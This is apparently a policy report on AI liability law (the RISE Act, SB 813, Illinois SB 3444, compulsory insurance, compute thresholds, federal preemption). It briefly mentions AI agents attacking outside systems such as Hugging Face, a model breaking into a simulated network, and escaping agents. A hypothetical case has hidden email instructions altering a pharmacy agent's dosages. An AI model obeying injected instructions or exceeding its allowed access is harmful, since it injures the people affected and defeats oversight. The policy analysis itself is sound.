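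Supporters of liability can reply that a company can't take back model weights once it publishes them, so it should consider the risk beforehand. This is fair when tests have shown that the model can do serious harm. But open models also benefit researchers and small businesses that pay the developer nothing. If developers had to pay for all the harm and received little of the benefit, they would publish too few models. The EU directive partly addresses this by exempting free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A large company that publishes weights to attract business might not qualify.

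## Liability shields, safe harbours and compulsory insurance

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they follow safety rules. Others would keep the liability in place and require developers to insure against it. Supporters of reduced liability see it as a bargain in which companies accept safety duties and victims lose some of their right to sue. How much of that right victims lose depends on how the protection is worded.

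### One lawsuit under four rules

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to manage repeat prescriptions. In January an approved body certifies that the agent meets a safety standard. In April the developer's engineers learn that outsiders can change dosages by hiding instructions in an email. The standard does not mention this attack, and managers postpone the repair. In June an attacker uses this method and a customer is seriously injured. She sues the developer for negligence, and her lawyers obtain the managers' emails about the delay.

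| Rule | What it means | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nobody can sue over this kind of harm | The customer loses, whatever the emails show |
| Conditional safe harbour | The developer is protected if it met stated conditions | She loses if a valid certificate was the only condition, but can go ahead if the developer also had to fix known flaws |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the developer was careful until she produces evidence that it was not | The emails probably overcome the presumption |
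| Compliance as evidence | The jury weighs the certificate with everything else | She has a good chance of winning |

A presumption of reasonable care may add little to the ordinary rule, because a victim who claims negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters more if the victim needs unusually strong evidence to overcome it. Immunity also has an effect not shown in the table, which is that a judge can dismiss the case before the two sides exchange documents, so the customer might never see the emails.

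### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. A developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over errors its product made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client.

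In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, tests and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and warn professionals about known failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

Senator Cynthia Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The bill's text supports her (U.S. Senate, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). The immunity excludes recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud, and it would not cover an agent that attacks a stranger, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

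Within professional work, however, the protection is broad, covering false or incomplete output "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". This is close to what a developer would be liable for under negligence law. Under the bill, a developer that discovers a serious new fault would have 30 days to update its documents, but would not have to repair the fault to keep its immunity.

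A patient could still sue the doctor. This is fair when the doctor could have spotted the error, such as an absurdly high dose, but less fair when only the developer could have found it. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes the opposite approach. It states that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the design choices, training data and test results. The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

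### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The original March 2025 version of California's SB 813 had a much wider shield. It let a developer defeat any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct, if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified its system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and noted that the shield also protected businesses using the certified system.

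The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving vehicles but keeps them on the road. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee added that businesses would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might help a victim show intent.

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care". The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already count compliance with a good standard in a company's favour, and that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier's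 standard was inadequate.

By the committee's hearing in April 2025, Senator McNerney had agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care, for developers only. A victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no shield in the June 2026 version. That version's only protection for companies was that missing a published standard could not by itself make them liable. The law that Governor Newsom signed in September treats an audit as evidence, the weakest of the four forms of protection.

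### Illinois's bill on mass harm

Illinois's SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for the largest disasters. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if the model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

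To be shielded from liability, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* adds that a developer could instead agree to follow the EU's safety requirements or sign a suitable agreement with a US federal agency.

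OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require published safety plans and make developers liable when a model causes a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Gabriel Weil, who has proposed punitive damages for near-catastrophes, told Munis OpenAI's position was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law on highly dangerous activities typically does not require victims to prove intent or recklessness.

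The bill's threshold also gives developers a strange incentive, because a careless developer whose model seriously injured 99 people could owe damages to all of them, but might owe nothing if the model injured 100. The bill would remove liability for disasters that cost more than a company owns, where liability is already weakest. Because California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, OpenAI would get this protection largely for work it has to do anyway.

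SB 3444 went to the Illinois Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the committee had until 24 April to act. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, its audit law.

### Should following the rules prevent lawsuits?

Anthropic's June framework says that complying with a federal safety regime should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability. According to Infocom, Amodei likewise proposed in November that new safety rules should supplement tort law and that companies should remain liable even when they comply.

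American courts have long taken a similar view. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

The main objection to Amodei's view is that a developer could follow every rule and still be found liable by a jury that knows what harm followed. A safe harbour would remove that uncertainty. Offering this protection in return for compliance makes sense if the standard makes products about as safe as reasonable care would, someone can verify compliance, and the protection leads companies to take precautions they would otherwise skip.

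State cybersecurity laws offer a precedent. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if they maintain a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. Connecticut's and Texas's laws block only punitive damages, and the Texas law applies only to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

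The bargain is plausible for these businesses because the frameworks reflect decades of experience and a small firm might not otherwise write a security program. The company must also prove its compliance in court, where the victim can challenge that claim.

Frontier AI is a harder case because its standards become outdated quickly. Ohio law gives a business up to a year to adapt when a framework changes. Models solved UK AISI's Zero Energy test sooner than the institute had predicted, and a safeguard designed for today's models may likewise be inadequate within a year.

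Meeting an outdated standard no longer shows that a company has taken reasonable care. Auditors can still verify compliance as easily as before, and companies have more reason to seek certification, because an old standard is cheap to meet and the legal protection is just as valuable. The number of certified companies could therefore rise while their products became less safe against current threats.

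Frequent updates would help keep standards current, and the June 2026 version of SB 813 called for a review at least once a year. A legislature could also make certificates expire after a few months and deny protection for flaws the developer already knew about. Treating compliance only as evidence is simpler, because a jury can consider how old the standard was.

Whether companies will join is also uncertain. The technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 813 in 2025, even though the bill offered their industry near-total immunity. In its review of OpenAI's policy framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties. A shield would weaken that backstop most where regulators had missed something.

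### Protecting outside testers

A different kind of safe harbour would protect people who look for faults in AI products without the developer's permission. Many companies' terms of service forbid such testing, and a researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards may lose their account or face a lawsuit.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they tested in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing flaws. To separate researchers from attackers, a company could let universities or other trusted organizations vet applicants. The policy report behind SB 53 also supported legal protection for outside evaluators, but the statute does not include it.

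Existing legal protection for researchers who test AI systems is patchy. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people with computer crimes for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

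Protecting testers is easier to justify than shielding developers from liability, because the public learns more and victims keep their rights. But the protection should cover only tests of the developer's own product. Otherwise it could cover tests like OpenAI's in July, which involved Hugging Face without its agreement.

### How insurance could make developers careful

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and could also reward caution. A small company that would otherwise skip a $3 million precaution against a $1 billion accident might take it if the law required $1 billion of cover. If the precaution lowered the insurer's expected payout by $6 million, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $6 million, twice the precaution's cost.

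Insurance encourages a company to take a precaution only if the insurer can check that the company has taken it and knows roughly how much it helps. Otherwise careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and being insured may make them less careful.

Car insurers can estimate risk from millions of crashes, but insurers of frontier AI have almost no losses to study. Even the Hugging Face break-in has no public damage estimate. If frontier developers had together operated for 50 company-years without a billion-dollar accident, each company's annual accident rate could still be as high as 6 per cent under the rule of three. Developers also replace their models so often that past losses may be a poor guide to the risks of the next model.

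Losses are also harder to insure when many businesses use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling $100 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If the losses all come from a single flaw in a model that every business uses, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion.

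Insurers have been cautious about covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, sell cover for certain AI errors.

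AI developers have little insurance compared with the damage lawmakers have in mind. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that several laws and bills use to define a catastrophe.

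### Would the nuclear model work?

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not offer enough cover for nuclear power plants. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and in 2024 extended it to 2065. The law now pays victims in layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
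3. Above roughly $16 billion in total, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

After a major release of radiation, operators also give up several legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The industry pool gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others.

The private layer was enough for a moderate accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The industry has never had to use the pool. A much larger disaster could exceed the scheme's limit. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at ¥7.9 trillion (nearly $70 billion at the time), more than four times the American limit.

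Cristian Trout argued in 2024 that frontier developers should face a similar combination of strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so each would have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear pool. Leading developers could afford that, but an AI disaster might ruin several of them at once by destroying demand for their products.

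A pool could also help victims who do not know whose model harmed them, a problem that does not arise in a nuclear accident because it is known which plant released the radiation. A fund could pay Hugging Face first and leave the developers to dispute responsibility afterwards.

Other differences make the nuclear scheme harder to copy for AI. A nuclear operator needs a federal licence, which regulators can withdraw if the operator does not pay into the pool, while no American law requires a licence to train a frontier model. Reactors stay in one place and engineers understand how they fail, whereas an AI model can run in thousands of places. A developer that gives its model away may also earn too little to pay into a pool.

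An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, proposes to solve the enforcement problem by requiring developers to hold a federal licence before they can sell shares to the public. Licensed developers would need insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". Executives who certified a model as safe without due care would face personal liability that no insurer could cover. The article concedes that money cannot repair an existential catastrophe, so the licence would also require independent evaluation and allow the government to stop training.

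Compulsory insurance seems most workable for losses on the scale of a computer break-in or a hospital shutdown, where insurers could build up a record of claims. Lawmakers could require it without copying the limit on liability used in nuclear law. In any larger disaster, that limit would work much like the shield in Illinois's SB 3444.

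## Which developers are covered, and by federal, state or voluntary rules

Most laws on AI security risks apply to only a few companies. Legislators want to cover developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is until its developer has trained and tested it. Legislators therefore use criteria that are easier to measure, mainly the computing power used in training, the company's revenue and its spending on AI.

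A developer can estimate computing power before training starts. For language models, the usual approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed and rented for $2 an hour each, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. A small start-up could not reach that threshold by accident.

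Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. Spending on AI can show that a company is building powerful models before it has many customers.

### The thresholds compared

The FRONTIER Act figures below come from the bill's text on Representative Trahan's House website. The Anthropic figures come from Baker Botts's description of the June framework behind Anthropic's draft bill.

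| Law or proposal | Model threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; more than $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties, including audits |
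| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act: large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic draft | "Very large" models; no figure in the summary | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
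| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None |

The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, so a company could not avoid coverage by moving its training into a subsidiary. Its June predecessor, the Great American AI Act, set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), that would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The FRONTIER Act's test also covers younger companies that spend heavily but have little revenue.

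Of these rules, only the EU's use a model's capabilities directly to decide whether it is covered. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk after considering its abilities and number of users, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

### Three invented companies

Suppose three companies offer models in both the United States and Europe:

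- A giant earns $30 billion a year, spends $20 billion a year on AI and has trained a model with 10^27 operations.
- A newcomer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earned its first $60 million last year. It has spent $2.5 billion on AI in three years, including $1.5 billion on research last year.
- A small company earns $10 million a year and has spent $100 million on AI in three years. It has published the weights of a strong model that it trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.

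| Rule | Giant | Newcomer | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | All duties | Basic duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | All duties, including a licensed verifier | Safety framework and yearly audit | None |
| Anthropic draft | Covered | Covered because of its spending | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If the newcomer had no sales, it would fall into the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier however much it spent, because the bill's higher tiers require both revenue and spending. This could easily happen, since Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Anthropic's test would still cover such a company, because spending alone is enough.

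The small company has duties only in Europe. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

### Are size thresholds fair, and do they work?

The argument for exempting small companies is that many compliance costs do not fall with company size. A $5 million audit would take half the annual revenue of a company earning $10 million, but only 0.5 per cent of the $1 billion in AI spending that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Exempting small companies also weakens the objection that safety rules entrench the largest developers, because those developers then pay more to comply than their smallest rivals do.

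This criticism is stronger for companies near a threshold. A developer could limit a training run to 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the rules, or delay sales that would move it into a higher tier. The FRONTIER Act eases the transition by giving companies that enter the large tier at least 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

A more serious problem is that efficient models can fall below the threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which it said performed about as well as leading closed models. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek-V3 was not known to pose a catastrophic risk, but it shows that a developer can approach the frontier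 with far less computing than the thresholds in these laws.

The gap is likely to widen. Researchers at MIT and Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years. Training thresholds also don't account for the performance a model gains when its user lets it work longer on each task.

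Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, considering efficiency gains, but could only raise the thresholds. This would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover efficient models if they became dangerous. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. In California, a state agency must recommend changes every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

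A computing threshold works best as a first filter, combined with a power like the Commission's to extend the rules to dangerous models below it. That power depends on someone testing models that developers have no duty to submit. Officials can test an open-weight model without permission, but only after its developer has published it.

### Open-weight and foreign models

None of the American thresholds exempts open-weight models. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a previously closed model can count as a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report.

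The bill is less clear about people who adapt someone else's model. It counts the computing power used for the original training along with any later fine-tuning, so a small company that slightly altered a downloaded frontier model might become a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by generally treating a company as a new model's developer only if its changes used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

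How much these gaps matter depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average delay at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Amodei estimated that American models led Chinese ones, many of which are open-weight, by 6 to 12 months at most. The two figures measure different things, benchmarks can miss weaknesses in practical work, and Amodei runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers. Still, the figures suggest that rules for closed models give defenders perhaps a year, and possibly much less, before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's simulated network in December 2026. With a delay of 6 to 12 months, an open model might do the same before the end of 2027.

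Supporters of open models reply that researchers and small businesses depend on them, and that defenders can run them on private data without sending it to another company. These are good reasons to keep duties light for most open models, but weaker reasons to exempt a model that has shown in tests that it can cause catastrophic harm, because its developer can't recall it once it is released.

Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company whose model Americans use. But if the company has no American office or assets, officials would struggle to inspect it or collect a fine. The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, which at least gives officials someone to contact.

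Another approach is to restrict buyers. Representative Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. This would protect government data from flaws in those models, but it would not stop a criminal from using one to attack a hospital.

### Should federal law replace state law?

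The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. These would have included laws on matters other than catastrophic risk, such as a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The clause would probably not block California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on general laws.

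The word "new" is ambiguous. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new because the law was already in force. A developer could reply that the clause bars states from enforcing such duties as well as adopting them.

The clause would also block state reporting rules for safety incidents involving any AI model, even though the bill itself requires reports only for models above 10^26 operations. The small company in the example would have no federal duty to report an incident, and states could not impose a special reporting duty on it.

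On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a "federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). States could keep stricter laws, but the federal rules would override weaker ones. Trahan has not released the full text. Representative Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill that would also set a floor, and says he would reject federal rules that prevent states from setting stricter ones.

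Even with a federal law that sets only minimum requirements, someone must decide whether state or federal law is stricter. SB 53 has a later reporting deadline than the FRONTIER Act but protects whistleblowers, which the original federal bill does not. US health-privacy law also lets stricter state rules stand, and officials compare state and federal law provision by provision. If Trahan's bill did the same, California could keep its whistleblower rules while the federal reporting deadline replaced its own.

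### The case for one national rule

Developers usually release the same model throughout the country, so one state's law can affect users everywhere. It is odd for California's voters to decide how much risk people in Texas should bear. In its March 2026 plan for legislation, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reports. Only the federal government can compare test results with classified intelligence or negotiate with other countries.

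Industry groups emphasize the cost of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It offers little evidence about frontier safety rules, because most state AI laws concern other subjects and the three main frontier laws use the same computing threshold and similar duties.

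Those laws still differ in their reporting deadlines and audit rules, and more states could add their own. But a developer can often satisfy several states by following the strictest rule, as carmakers have long done with emissions standards. That doesn't work if two states' rules conflict, but such conflicts are a better argument for overriding the conflicting rules than for overriding all state rules.

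The Institute for Law & AI gives a separate reason for a federal statute. It criticizes the government for using legal powers that Congress did not design for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. Congress could correct this without displacing any state law.

### The case for state experiments

States have acted while Congress has not. California required safety frameworks, Illinois added audits, and the FRONTIER Act borrows from both. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If Congress sets the rules now, states will have less room to respond to dangers it did not foresee.

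On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the June draft's three-year freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to overturn state laws. The warning is plausible because companies could argue about where "development" ends and use begins. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause addresses part of this criticism, but lawyers could still argue over the meaning of "new".

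The first reports on the state frontier AI laws have not yet come out, so a federal rule that replaced those laws in early 2027 would end the state experiments before there was much evidence of their results. A federal minimum that states could exceed would let the experiments continue, although developers would still have to follow several sets of rules.

Opinion about the preemption clause has shifted as the clause has narrowed. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, had concerns about the June draft but welcomed the FRONTIER Act's "narrower preemption", according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the clause in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

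### How Utah's HB 286 failed

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives and a former sales manager at Google, proposed a bill much like SB 53. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and might foreseeably attract minors would also have needed a child-protection plan. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

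A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the measure, calling it "an unfixable bill". HB 286 then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but the bill might have died without it.

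The White House had no legal power to block the bill, but it could pressure legislators from its own party. Its opposition extended even to HB 286, which relied mainly on disclosure, the lightest kind of AI safety rule. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

Such pressure doesn't always work. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it.

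### The administration's position

The Trump administration wants few binding rules, and wants Congress rather than the states to write them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls President Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and describes state laws as inconsistent and costly. David Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

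In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from receiving some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that displacing state laws will need a bipartisan compromise, which is even more likely now that Democrats have won both chambers.

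The administration has preferred to handle frontier safety through agreements. Fortune (2026) reports that its June 2026 order on reviewing models before release was voluntary and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it. Their praise is weak evidence that the policy is adequate, because the order required nothing of them.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The executives agreed to measures including internal controls, a board committee, and internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The accord leaves room for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP.

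In October, Trump's AI task force warned developers to remedy harm from AI incidents. In November, Amodei, one of the six signatories, called for binding rules. In early December, AP reported that it was unclear how government supervision would work or how much the companies would accept.

The best argument for the accord is speed, because the companies could hire auditors at once, while the FRONTIER Act's first licensed assessments might arrive about two years after enactment. Companies may also share more with officials who cannot fine them. But each company can interpret its own promises or abandon them, and the accord does not bind Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. A state could perhaps sue a signatory for deceiving the public if the company broke a specific promise, as California alleges OpenAI did with its safety promises. Vague promises would be harder to enforce this way.

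### The argument from competition with China

Representative Houchin, a Republican supporter of the June draft, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" with fifty different state laws. The argument depends on the assumptions that safety rules would slow American companies substantially, that Chinese companies would not face a similar burden, and that losing the lead would be more dangerous than the risks the rules reduce.

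The first assumption is weak for disclosure rules, because writing a report takes little time compared with training a model. It is more plausible for rules that require repeated reviews before release. The second assumption is only partly true. China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, but its rules focus heavily on political content and give little indication of how China would handle an AI agent that escapes.

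The third is the hardest to judge. A hostile state with the best hacking model could do great damage, but so could an American model that its developer failed to control. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, treats cooperation with China as part of safety policy, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He plans a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests and ways to verify them. Shared tests could reduce the fear that only one side is being careful, but China would have to take part, and each side would worry about revealing secrets.

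Critics can also point to the administration's chip policy, which affects the American lead more directly than safety reports do. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. The approvals make it harder for the administration to argue that the United States cannot have safety rules while racing China, though they do not prove that such rules are harmless.
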